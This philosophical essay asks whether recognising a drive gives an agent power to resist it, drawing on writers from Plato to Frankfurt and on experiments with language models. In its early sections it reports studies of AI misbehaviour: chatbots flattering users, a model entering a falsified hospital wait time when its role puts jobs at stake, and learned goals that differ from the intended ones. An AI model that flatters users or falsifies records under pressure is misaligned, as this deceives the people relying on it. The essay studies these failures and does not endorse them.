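# Whether recognising a drive gives an agent any power to resist it

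## What does it mean to recognise a drive, and what would count as resisting it?

Self-control is the capacity to act as one judges best when a craving, a habit or an emotion pulls the other way. Philosophers have argued about its failures since Plato, and psychologists study them in laboratories and clinics. Researchers in artificial intelligence have recently begun to run related experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of this work bears on whether an agent gains any control by knowing what is moving it.

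A smoker finishes dinner, recognises a craving as the one that comes every evening, and lights up. Mylopoulos and Pacherie's *Self-Control as Hybrid Skill* describes a similar smoker who knows that they tend to crave cigarettes after dinner, but uses that knowledge to plan around the craving. So the same self-knowledge can accompany either giving in or resisting.

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that his flimsy argument is brilliant and, when another asks whether flattery harms people, clearly explains why it does. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They did not ask the models for a view of such praise, so pairing it with an explanation of its harms is only an illustration.

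"Drive" can cover both cases if it means a standing disposition that pushes an agent towards a kind of action. Applied to a model, the word describes what it tends to do and implies no feeling. Even "sycophancy" may suggest too much. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that what looks like servile intent in chatbots is closer to complacency, an almost complete lack of internal pressure to check users' claims. That may well be right, but a reliable tendency to go along with people is still a disposition, whatever its cause.

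An agent recognises a drive when it correctly represents the drive as part of itself or as moving it now. Resistance is any process in the agent that makes the action a drive favours less likely than it would otherwise be. Both definitions are deliberately broad, and each covers cases that differ in important ways.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose numbers nobody writes by hand. The network takes in text as words or pieces of words, turns each piece into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every piece that could come next. The program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps, and because the choices are usually random, the same question can get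 different answers on different runs.

The network uses two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while people use the network. The activations are temporary values that the network computes from its input, and they change with every word it processes. A tendency to flatter is in the weights, in the sense that the same weights will produce flattery in many unrelated conversations. Anything specific to one conversation, such as that this user seems proud of his poem, can show up only in the activations and in the text itself.

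Many recent models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so a model can in effect read its own reasoning as it continues. If a model writes "this praise is more than the poem deserves" in its chain of thought, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything after it. It could therefore change the answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

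In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or agent. In one common method, people rate answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* relays OpenAI's explanation that this went wrong because the raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers, and the reward model learned to score such answers higher.

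Post-training can greatly change what a model does under temptation. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared two assistants post-trained from the same Llama 3.1 starting weights. Meta's own version sometimes took actions under pressure that it had judged wrong. The test detected no such tendency in Tulu 3, the version from the research institute Ai2.

Training can also give a system drives that its makers did not intend. This worry underlies the inner alignment problem, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek red things, and nobody would discover this until it met a blue door.

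### Grades of recognition

A smoker who says "I know I have a problem" could mean several things. She may mean that she knows she has the drive in general, which she can know even when she feels no craving. Mylopoulos and Pacherie put this knowledge under "strategic control", their name for the part of self-control that rests on knowing one's triggers, temptations and usual patterns.

A person may know that she has a recurring drive, and she may also notice it as it acts, which takes attention at the right moment. She can do either without the other. A former smoker can list all her triggers and still light a cigarette before she notices that she wants one. A teenager at a party can feel a strong urge without knowing that it will return next week.

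Something like this split appears in language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, in four families of models, training a model to predict its own reply to a single prompt improved that skill but not its knowledge of how it tends to behave across situations. The parallel is loose, because predicting a reply is not quite the same as noticing a drive as it operates. But the result does mean that a good score on one kind of self-knowledge is poor evidence of another.

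Another kind of recognition is knowing where the drive came from. The smoker might trace hers to nicotine and to ten years of cigarettes after meals. A chatbot can trace its own to raters and reward models, but this explanation deserves some suspicion. It is common in the text that models learn from, so a model can repeat it without drawing on anything about its own case. The explanation may be true of chatbots in general but false of the one giving it.

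Finally, she may judge that she should not act on the drive, which goes beyond knowing about it. A contented smoker can notice every craving and see no reason to resist any of them.

The verdict can also be mistaken. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an AI agent that correctly identifies a security hole in a piece of software. An evaluator with an excellent record then wrongly warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning and judges its own conclusion unjustified, but continues to believe it. Dropping the conclusion would look like self-correction, but the agent would lose a true and useful belief. Agolli is writing about beliefs, but the same applies to urges. Someone who overrides a kindly impulse because of a bad principle has successfully resisted the impulse, but has acted worse by doing so.

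A further distinction in Agolli's paper helps clarify what it means to say that a machine "knows" something. A system may *contain* information, meaning that someone examining its internal states could recover it. It may *use* the information, so that the information shapes which conclusions the system reaches and keeps. And the information may be *available* to the system when it assesses itself. These do not always occur together. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern in a model's activations that reliably marks flattery. If nothing the model does or reports depends on that pattern, the engineer recognises the flattery, but it seems generous to say that the model does.

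### Grades of resistance

One way to resist a drive is to weaken it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe a 2011 study by Wiers and colleagues in which patients with alcohol problems practised pushing a joystick away when pictures of alcohol appeared. Their automatic pull towards alcohol turned into a tendency to avoid it, and a year later they had done better in treatment than patients who got sham training or none. Some of the patients learned the response only implicitly, so a drive can apparently weaken without much insight into how. (They were all in treatment, though, and presumably knew they had the drive.)

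Another way to resist a drive is to block the action while the drive stays at full strength. Sripada (2020), in *The atoms of self-control*, bases his account on what he calls response pulses, states lasting a fraction of a second that each bring about a simple response unless something intervenes. In one laboratory task, people watch a cross move left or right and, on some trials, have to look the opposite way. They understand the instruction and want to follow it, but even after hundreds of trials their gaze starts to move with the cross and they have to override it every time. Sripada thinks that resisting a craving is a long, skilled series of such overrides. If so, knowing better does not stop the pulses and can help only with overriding them.

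The smoker can also avoid the occasion to smoke by keeping no cigarettes at home or going for a walk after a meal. Or the drive can disappear, as cravings sometimes do after years without a cigarette, leaving nothing to resist. Removing a drive from a language model means changing its weights, which developers can do with more training but a model in ordinary use cannot do to itself. A chatbot that stops flattering users because its developers retrained it has lost the drive to flatter rather than resisted it.

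Philosophers usually sort ways of resisting a desire by timing. Synchronic self-control is control over a desire while it is active, and blocking is the clearest example. Diachronic self-control happens in advance, when the agent takes steps to make a foreseen desire weaker or harder to act on. The distinction isn't sharp, though. *Will-powered* (2022) points out that people typically need willpower to carry out their plans for avoiding temptation. For example, a smoker who planned to avoid a cigarette by going for a walk may still need willpower to get up from the table.

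It is fairly clear how some grades of recognition could help with some grades of resistance. General knowledge of a drive helps a person avoid the occasion, because they have it before the craving starts. Once the craving has started, they need to notice it to block or deflect it. However, Mylopoulos and Pacherie note that in the moment it often helps to turn attention *away* from the tempting thing, though a person must first be aware of it to do so. It is less clear how knowing the origin of a drive helps. It may identify a cue to avoid, but plenty of people can explain exactly why they smoke, and the explanation doesn't seem to help them.

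Resistance can fail through akrasia or compulsion. Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives this as the traditional meaning of weakness of will. Compulsion is being moved by a desire that one could not have resisted in the circumstances. The usual example is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his craving and always gives in to it. In *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, Gorman calls this account of compulsion the orthodox view and rejects it. Gorman proposes that a compulsive agent acts on a desire in order to get rid of it, not because she approves of its object.

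On the orthodox definitions, the akratic smoker had the power to refrain but did not use it, whereas the compulsive smoker lacked that power. An observer could not tell the two apart just by watching them smoke.

### The with-and-without test

If a survey found that smokers who describe their cravings in precise detail smoke less than others, that would not show that insight helps. People who have already decided to quit pay more attention to their cravings, and people with mild cravings have more leisure to observe them. A survey could also hide a real benefit. Strong cravings are easier to notice than weak ones, so noticing could go along with more smoking even if it helps everyone who does it.

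The better test compares the same agent in the same situation with the recognition and without it. Recognition adds to resistance if

P(action | situation, recognition) < P(action | situation, no recognition),

that is, if the action the drive favours is less probable when the agent recognises the drive and everything else stays as it was. A correlation between insight and restraint does not pass. Nobody can rerun a person's evening, so with people the nearest substitute is to assign them at random to two groups, prompt recognition in one, and compare the averages. Language models allow something closer to the ideal, since a researcher can give the same weights the same text many times over and change one passage.

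It is hard to change whether an agent recognises a drive without changing anything else. Asking a smoker to attend to her craving also makes her pause, gives her something else to do, and suggests that somebody disapproves. Telling a chatbot "you tend to flatter people" may work simply as an order to stop. The comparison group therefore needs the same interruption with different content.

Researchers also have to rule out ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this by analysing only cases in which the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, so when it agrees with a user that 18 minus 12 is 5, the reason isn't that it can't do the subtraction.

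Even if recognising a drive makes no difference to what an agent does, the agent may have gained a power to resist it and not used it. This is easier to dismiss when the agent has some reason to resist, as a smoker who is trying to quit does.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment comes close to this design. In one of its scenarios, Dana works in the office of a hospital where the average emergency-room wait last quarter was thirty-eight minutes. The state board pays a bonus for anything under thirty, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on it. Asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Ai2, settles on entering the true figure. When the prompt puts the model in Dana's place and asks for a single letter, it enters twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Without the bonus and the threat to the jobs, falsifying is no longer the majority choice.

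Reblitz-Richardson calls the difference between what a model says is right as an observer and what it does in the situation a judgment-action gap. The gap alone does not show what recognition adds, and some of it could come from the format, because the model reasons before it judges but must act with the first thing it writes. A further comparison addresses this by having the model, before it acts, either reason about what is at stake or do a non-moral writing task of matched length. Both OLMo-3 and Meta's version of Llama 3.1 made the wrong choice less often after reasoning about the stakes, whether or not the pressure was present.

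The weights, the scenarios and the amount of writing all stayed the same, so the content of the reasoning probably made the difference. But the model was reasoning about the hospital and the people in it, and the exercise didn't require it to represent a drive of its own. The result is therefore better evidence about thinking before acting than about self-knowledge.

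## How can someone knowingly do what they judge to be worse?

Philosophers writing about akrasia have mostly asked about knowledge of which action is better, and less about knowledge of the drive behind the worse one. A smoker who lights up after dinner may know both that she would do better not to smoke and that this is the craving she gets every evening. Either kind of knowledge might help her resist, and the main theories disagree about how much.

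### Can anyone do wrong knowingly?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that knowing what is better is enough to make a person do it. He rejects what he says is the view of most people, that anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave.

Socrates starts from a premise that he gets the others to grant, that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People do call some pleasures bad, but only because they lead to disease or poverty, which are bad because they are painful. The usual excuse is that a man did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him. If pleasure and good are the same thing, the excuse becomes that he did what he knew was bad because good overcame him, and Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. It can only mean that the man accepted a large evil in return for a small good, and Socrates thinks nobody who saw their sizes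 correctly would do that.

Plato's Socrates compares giving in to pleasure to an error of eyesight. Pleasures, like objects, look bigger when they are near. An art of measurement would correct for the distance and make the appearance powerless. He concludes that giving in to pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree" (Lamb's 1924 translation), and that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

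On this view, a correct judgement gives complete control. Recognising the craving also has some use, because measuring tonight's cigarette properly includes knowing that its nearness adds to its appeal.

The comparison with eyesight can also count against Socrates. Somebody who knows that a distant tower is taller than a nearby house still sees the house as bigger. His knowledge keeps him from saying anything false about the tower, but it doesn't change how the house looks. In the same way, a pleasure that still looks big may attract him even when he knows it is smaller than it looks.

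In 1952, R. M. Hare defended a view similar to the Socratic one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is partly to command oneself to do it, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if he can. Someone who seems to act against his judgment must therefore either be unable to do otherwise or be reporting only what other people think he ought to do. J. L. Austin gave a good counterexample, in which an ice-cream dessert is divided into one portion for each diner and he takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly, and it is hard to believe that all of them are helpless or insincere.

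Plato himself allowed for inner conflict in the *Republic*. A man called Leontius is walking outside the walls of Athens when he sees the bodies of executed criminals. He wants to look and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covers his face for a while, then gives in. He opens his eyes wide, runs up to the corpses, and curses his eyes, telling them to enjoy the lovely sight.

Plato uses the story of Leontius to show that anger can fight appetite and so must be a different part of the soul. Reason is the third part, and *Freedom and Temptation* notes that each part has its own pleasures and desires. Leontius recognises and condemns his drive while it is moving him, but he still gives in. His anger may explain why he resisted briefly, with his face covered. That suggests reason needs the help of a feeling, and that recognising a drive matters partly because it can provoke such a feeling.

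A defender of the *Protagoras* could reply that Leontius felt disgust but didn't *know* that looking was worse. This reply makes the Socratic claim hard to refute but much less useful, since by that standard very few people know anything about how to live.

### Knowledge that is not in use

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, says that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. He then tries to save as much of it as he can. He first dismisses an easy compromise, that people act only against weak opinions and never against knowledge. Some people, he points out, are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. His own answer in chapter 3 has four steps:

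1. A person can have knowledge without using it. It would be strange to act against knowledge that one is using at that moment, but there is nothing strange about acting against knowledge that one merely has.
2. Acting on a rule takes two premises, a universal one such as "dry food is good for everyone" and a particular one such as "this food is dry". Someone may be using the first and not the second.
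3. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have their knowledge in an even weaker sense, because in that state they cannot call on it. Anger and sexual appetite change the body too, and put people in a similar condition.
4. Suppose a person holds a rule against tasting something, and also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. If appetite is present, it moves her towards the sweet thing. She then either lacks the premise that would have brought the case under the rule, or has it only as words.

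Aristotle answers the objection that people who give in often say, correctly, that they shouldn't. He argues that saying this doesn't prove they know it. A drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. Beginners in a science can string its phrases together before they understand them, because the knowledge takes time to become part of them. Aristotle also compares the words of akratic people to lines spoken by actors.

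If Aristotle is right, the smoker who says "I know I shouldn't" as she strikes the match may know it only as a drunk man knows the verses of Empedocles he is reciting. Saying it gives her no control, and it isn't good evidence that she has the knowledge in a form that could. Aristotle admits that this brings him close to Socrates, because on his account passion never overcomes knowledge in the full sense, only the perception that this case falls under the rule.

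The rest of Book VII may not fit with this. In chapter 7 Aristotle distinguishes impetuous people, who act before they deliberate, from weak people, who deliberate and then fail to stand by their conclusion. The impetuous smoker is easy to explain, since she never thought "this is one of the cigarettes I gave up". But the weak smoker seems to have had that thought. Aristotle could say that she loses it when the passion arrives. That may be true of rage, but it is a strange thing to say about Austin and his dessert.

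Aristotle also writes in chapter 7 that some people see an emotion coming, rouse themselves and their reasoning beforehand, and are not defeated by it, just as people can avoid being ticklish by tickling first. So recognising a drive early enough does help, and recognising it can also help afterwards. In chapter 8 he says that vicious people are unaware of their vice, while the akratic person is aware of her akrasia, which is why she tends to regret what she did and can still change.

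### Understanding a passion

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) contains two claims about knowledge and emotion that seem to conflict. He calls both emotions and desires "affects". A passion is an affect partly caused by things outside us, and he thinks our idea of it is confused.

The pessimistic claim is in Part IV. Proposition 7 holds that only a stronger and opposite affect can restrain an affect. Proposition 14 applies this to moral knowledge: true knowledge of good and evil cannot restrain an affect by being true, but only in so far as it is itself an affect. The smoker's judgment that smoking is bad for her is, for Spinoza, a kind of sadness of which she is conscious. It has a certain strength. If the craving is stronger, she smokes, and the truth of her judgment makes no difference. He illustrates the general point with the sun, which appears to be about two hundred feet away and goes on appearing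 so after we learn the real distance. (This is the same trouble that the tower made for Socrates.)

Spinoza argues optimistically in Part V of the *Ethics* that a passion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it (Proposition 3). He adds that the better we know an affect, the more it is in our power.

Strictly speaking, the two propositions are consistent. Proposition 14 is about knowing what is good, whereas the proposition in Part V is about understanding the passion itself, which is much closer to recognising a drive. Their conclusions also differ, because an affect that ceases to be a *passion* might continue as an affect that the person now produces through her own understanding.

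If only an affect can restrain an affect, understanding a craving must bring some affect with it to have any force. Spinoza thinks it does, because the mind takes joy in its own activity when it understands something. But nothing guarantees that this joy will be strong enough to restrain the craving. Spinoza therefore goes too far in Part V when he says that a passion ceases to be a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it. He more or less concedes this later in the same part, where he writes that people can understand their affects at least in part, and that such knowledge may shrink the place of the passions in the mind without removing them. The Part V claim is consistent with the claim that only an affect can restrain an affect if we read it as a matter of degree.

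His proof is also open to doubt. It treats a clear idea of a passion and the passion itself as the same thing considered in two ways, so that clarifying one clarifies the other. But the sun still looks close to an astronomer who understands perfectly why it does. The smoker's craving may likewise survive a full explanation, though she may be less likely to mistake it for a reason. Whether it moves her less would have to be tested.

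### A judgment that stops short of action

Donald Davidson put the modern version of the puzzle in three principles in 1970. The wording here is simplified:

- P1. If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
- P2. If she judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
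- P3. There are akratic actions.

Suppose someone is choosing between going to bed and having another drink. If she judges that going to bed is better, then by P2 she wants to do it more, and by P1 she goes to bed if she intentionally does either. So she never intentionally drinks against her judgment, and P3 looks false. Davidson nevertheless found all three principles convincing.

Donald Davidson answers this question by separating two kinds of judgment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hercule Poirot may conclude that the evidence he has seen, taken together, points to Colonel Mustard, but not yet that Mustard did it, since he may want more evidence first. His judgment about the evidence is conditional, because it is relative to what he has seen so far. A judgment that Mustard is guilty would be unconditional, or "all-out".

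Practical judgments can have the same two forms:

Conditional: in the light of everything I have considered, *a* is better than *b*.
All-out: *a* is better than *b*.

P2 is about all-out judgments. But Davidson defines the akratic person as acting against a judgment of what is best "all things considered", which is conditional. She can make that judgment in favour of bed without going on to make an all-out one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson's view even implies that she makes an all-out judgment in favour of the drink. She doesn't contradict herself, because the two judgments have different forms. But she is irrational, because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires her to do what she judges best on all the available relevant reasons.

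People can act against their better judgment without being tempted. Davidson gives the example of lying comfortably in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay there and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them.

Recognition plays a modest role in this theory. The smoker can add the thought "this is only my evening craving" to her other considerations, and it may well make her conditional judgment more accurate. But the judgment stays conditional however many considerations go into it. A habit of following the principle of continence would take her through the last step, and more self-knowledge doesn't supply that habit.

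Michael Bratman objects with the example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. A friend suggests that he must think drinking is best. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, yet he is drinking. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped at a conditional judgment, like Poirot waiting for more evidence. If his report is accurate, people can act against all-out judgments too, and P1 or P2 is false.

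Many philosophers would reject P2. Alfred Mele, for instance, holds that how strongly a desire moves someone can differ from how highly she rates its object. This would allow Sam to knowingly do what he judges to be worse. But if the desire that moves him is much stronger than his values would suggest, he begins to seem overpowered by it.

### Could the weak person have resisted?

*Weakness of Will* (Mele, 2005) sets out an argument Gary Watson made in 1977. A drinker judges that she should stop, chooses to stop, and has another drink. Watson considers three explanations of why she didn't resist if she could have, and rejects each. The first is that she chose not to, but Watson thinks she would then have had to change her mind about what was best, so she wouldn't have been acting against her judgment. The second is that she thought resisting wasn't worth the effort, but her judgment that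 she should stop already implied that it was. The third is that she underestimated the effort, but that would be a mistake about difficulty rather than weakness. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist.

That makes her as unfree as someone acting under compulsion, but Watson still distinguishes the two. *Resisting ‘Weakness of the Will’* (Levy, 2011) summarises his view as being that people count as weak when they give in to desires they *ought* to have been able to resist. Ordinary self-control would have been enough for the weak drinker, and she is to blame for lacking it, whereas the compelled person faces a desire that ordinary self-control could not have handled. On this view, recognising the desire gives neither of them any power to resist it at the moment of drinking. Recognition could only have helped earlier, by showing the weak drinker that she needed to develop more self-control.

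Mele replies that a person can judge an action best without choosing it. In his example, a smoker named Joe judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit by midnight. When his partner asks whether that is his resolution, Joe says not yet, because he still has to decide to quit. His answer makes sense, so he has apparently made the judgment without yet making the choice.

Watson was thinking of people who have already made the choice, and Mele gives another example of such a person. Two boys plan to become blood brothers, and Alex judges it best to cut his palm at once. He moves the knife towards his hand but stops just short of the skin, because he hates the idea of cutting himself. He has dropped his choice, but he hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and he is annoyed with himself.

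This seems to show that choosing not to go on is different from changing one's judgment. It is less clear that Alex could have gone on. In Mele's story he tries again without looking and manages to cut his palm, but that doesn't show he could have done it while watching the knife. Alex did learn something about his own aversion from the first attempt, though, and could use it in the second.

Mele's broader answer is that few desires are irresistible, since people can usually do something to weaken them. They can think about what they would gain by holding out, or picture a wedge of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. On this account, the weak person could have used such methods but didn't. Michael Smith similarly distinguishes weakness from compulsion by saying that the weak person has rational capacities the compelled person lacks. Recognising a craving could then matter a good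 deal, because nobody sets out to weaken a desire she hasn't noticed. But this raises Watson's question again, because it doesn't explain why someone who has noticed a craving and knows how to weaken it doesn't do so.

### Keeping a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had misidentified weakness of will, which he took to be giving up a resolution that one should have kept. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to resist inclinations she expects to have later. For example, someone might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she knows how lazy she will feel. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg.

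On Tuesday, she may no longer think that running would be best. Holton would still call her weak-willed, though she wouldn't be akratic by the traditional definition.

On this account, recognising a drive helps when the agent makes her resolution. Unless she foresees on Monday that she will feel lazy on Tuesday, she has no reason to make a resolution to run instead of an ordinary plan. When Tuesday comes, she needs to not reconsider. Dwelling on her laziness then, however accurately, might even do harm if it leads her to ask again whether the run is worth it.

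Keeping a resolution isn't always sensible. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Alison McIntyre accepts that if he gives up and drinks, he has failed at managing himself, but she denies that this makes him irrational, since sticking to the resolution would be worse.

McIntyre also compares two people who break a resolution, one who admits that she is doing the worse thing and one who persuades herself that it was the better thing after all. She thinks the first is usually more rational, and that staying clear-headed under temptation is "a modest accomplishment" even for someone who gives in. This counts in favour of recognition, but the accomplishment is in thinking honestly and doesn't make the worse action any less likely.

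Some of the dispute was about what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Holton and May later ran their own experiments and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that neither Holton nor Mele had been quite right, and that people apply the term loosely, guided by several factors. Renaming the phenomenon still doesn't explain how Sam can keep drinking his bottle of wine while thinking he should stop.

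### When the judgment itself changes

Levy doubts that cases like Sam's are common. He thinks people who give in have usually changed their judgment for a short time. At noon the smoker sincerely thinks she shouldn't smoke tonight, but at nine she sincerely thinks she may as well. Holton calls this "judgment shift".

Levy's evidence came from experiments on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In one experiment, dieters who had done a task requiring self-control ate more ice cream than dieters who hadn't, and more than non-dieters who had done the same task. This result is consistent with a loss of control, but it doesn't show whether desire overpowered the dieters' judgment or changed it.

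A study of film choices seemed to settle whether temptation overpowers people's judgment or changes it. Researchers asked people to pick a film to watch several days later, and the depleted ones picked fewer highbrow films. Levy argues that the pull of a pleasure several days away is too weak to overpower anyone's judgment, so the judgment must have changed. In another study, depleted people found weak arguments more convincing than other people did, but strong arguments no more convincing. Levy suggests that temptation easily brings to mind arguments for giving in, and that a depleted person lacks the resources to reject them.

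The film study gives Levy only indirect support, because nobody observed a judgment changing. He infers from the other group's choices that the depleted people would normally have thought highbrow films better. George Ainslie has proposed another explanation, that people keep their general judgment but make an exception for the present occasion. Levy answers that the depleted people chose lighter films for the future too, but he accepts that the exceptions Ainslie describes seem common.

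People's own reports also contradict Levy's claim. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, for example, says that he often knows perfectly well that he shouldn't be eating ice cream as he eats it. Levy replies that people can know something without thinking it at that moment, and that they are unreliable at reporting their own mental states. Levy also has to explain why a shift in judgment is weakness and not just a change of mind. He answers that the shift is brief, it doesn't come from deliberation, and the person regrets it later.

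In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an online discussion among philosophers and psychologists, Levy writes that he is no longer confident in the depletion account because crucial experiments have since failed to replicate. He still accepts judgment shift but explains it differently. On his new account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and a sign that a reward is available can conflict with a prediction that the person won't take it. One way to remove the conflict is to revise the judgment, so that taking the reward now seems right. He calls this explanation speculative, and thinks weakness of will has several causes that people can't reliably tell apart by introspection.

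Julia Haas offers a rival explanation in the same discussion. She argues that the brain has several systems for choosing actions, including a deliberative one and a habitual one, and that control goes to whichever is likely to be most accurate in the situation. In a familiar setting, the habitual system often gets control, even when something important has changed. The deliberative system can therefore represent the better option correctly while habit produces the action. This would explain how Davidson could brush his teeth while knowing that he should stay in bed.

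If Haas is right, the smoker can keep an accurate judgment throughout the evening and still not act on it. If Levy is right, she loses the judgment when she needs it, though she may still recognise the craving. At nine o'clock she can know it is the usual craving and still think she ought to give in to it after such a hard day. Knowing that her judgment tends to shift at this hour would give her a reason to distrust it, but she would have to remember this just when arguments for smoking come to mind most easily.

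## Is the unwilling addict really unable to stop?

Levy and Haas disagree about whether the smoker still has her better judgment when she lights up at nine o'clock. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who is imaginary, never loses his better judgment. He hates his craving before, during and after taking the drug, but he takes it every time. His case seems to show that a person can know exactly what is moving him, and want to be rid of it, without having any power over it, though real addicts may not be much like him.

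### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt described the unwilling addict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). The paper is mostly about what makes someone a person. Animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. Frankfurt thinks people can also have second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires.

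Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example of such a second-order desire is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he can't. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that does move someone his "will", and says that his will is free if he is free to have the will he wants.

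He then compares three men with the same addiction:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of and always loses.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may be clever about getting hold of the drug. He doesn't care which desire moves him, so he has no second-order volition.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would do what he could to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted. Frankfurt nevertheless says that he takes it freely and may be morally responsible, since he also wants the craving to move him.

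Frankfurt asks his readers to *suppose* that the first two men inevitably give in, and he later gives the willing addict's craving the same irresistible force. He presents no evidence that real cravings are like this, and he doesn't need any, because he is using the addicts to explain a distinction. But since the example assumes that they are powerless, it can't be used to show that they are.

Frankfurt's example of the three addicts shows that someone can disown a desire without controlling it, but it can't show that disowning a desire never helps to control it. The men have the same physical craving and different attitudes to it, and they all take the drug. However, Frankfurt decided that outcome in advance, so comparing the men doesn't test whether disowning the craving helps.

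Frankfurt doesn't claim that wanting a particular desire to win never helps it win. He says some people are kind whenever they want to be, without effort, while others have to struggle. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, points out that on one of Frankfurt's definitions, a person with free will could have made a different desire effective. This seems to imply that second-order volitions can cause one desire to win instead of another. If so, the unwilling addict lacks a power that other people have to some degree.

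### Why should a higher-order desire have authority?

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that Frankfurt hadn't explained what is special about second-order volitions, since they are just more desires. If a smoker wants a cigarette, wants to refrain, and also wants to act on the desire to refrain, she has three desires instead of two. Watson asks why she couldn't be a wanton about the new desire, not caring whether it prevails. A third-order desire in favour of it would raise the same question.

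Frankfurt anticipated the regress and wrote that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a desire, so that no question about higher orders remains. Watson thinks such identification is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go to a higher order. If it means something more, he argues, then commitment, rather than the ordering of desires, explains what makes a desire the person's own.

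Watson's own account replaces higher and lower desires with a distinction between valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing at all good in doing so. For Watson, an action is unfree when the agent's motives conflict with his values and he is unable to do what he values most. People also usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires should move them to act, and the answer gives them a reason to want some desires to do so.

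This seems closer to how most people deliberate. It doesn't settle whether the addict could have stopped, though, because a weak person's values and motives come apart too. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. (His 1977 argument that the weak person couldn't have resisted either came two years later.)

Frankfurt replied to Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being of a higher order, and he gave decision a much larger role. His example is someone checking a sum. She could go on checking forever, but at some point she decides without reservation to accept the answer, because she believes further checks would only confirm it. Stopping then isn't arbitrary, because she has no remaining doubt. In the same way, a person can decide for one desire and against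 another, and so make the first fully her own.

In *Identification*, his lecture notes for a course at MIT, Holton (2009) doubts that checking a sum is a good model for inner conflict. Someone checking a sum decides that she has checked enough, but someone torn between two desires has to take a side, and the desire she rejects becomes what Frankfurt calls an "outlaw". Taking sides also doesn't guarantee a consistent result, since a person could decide for A over B, B over C and C over A.

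Frankfurt later stopped basing identification on decision. He said instead that a person identifies with a higher-order desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no interest in changing it. This stops the regress, but Rostbøll argues that it makes the free person look a lot like the wanton, who has no interest in changing his desires either. Rostbøll thinks we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied, since her satisfaction could be something that just happened to her.

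Even if Frankfurt had answered Watson completely, he would only have explained why the unwilling addict's opposition to the drug represents him better than his craving does. His opposition could have this authority and still be too weak to stop him from taking the drug. Joseph Butler made a similar point about conscience in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that it would govern the world if it had as much strength as it has right.

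### Observing a desire and making up one's mind

The unwilling addict may know his craving in the wrong way. He could have learned about it as a psychologist would, by noticing what he does and feels and predicting that he will do the same again. Richard Moran distinguishes this from knowing what one thinks or intends by making up one's mind.

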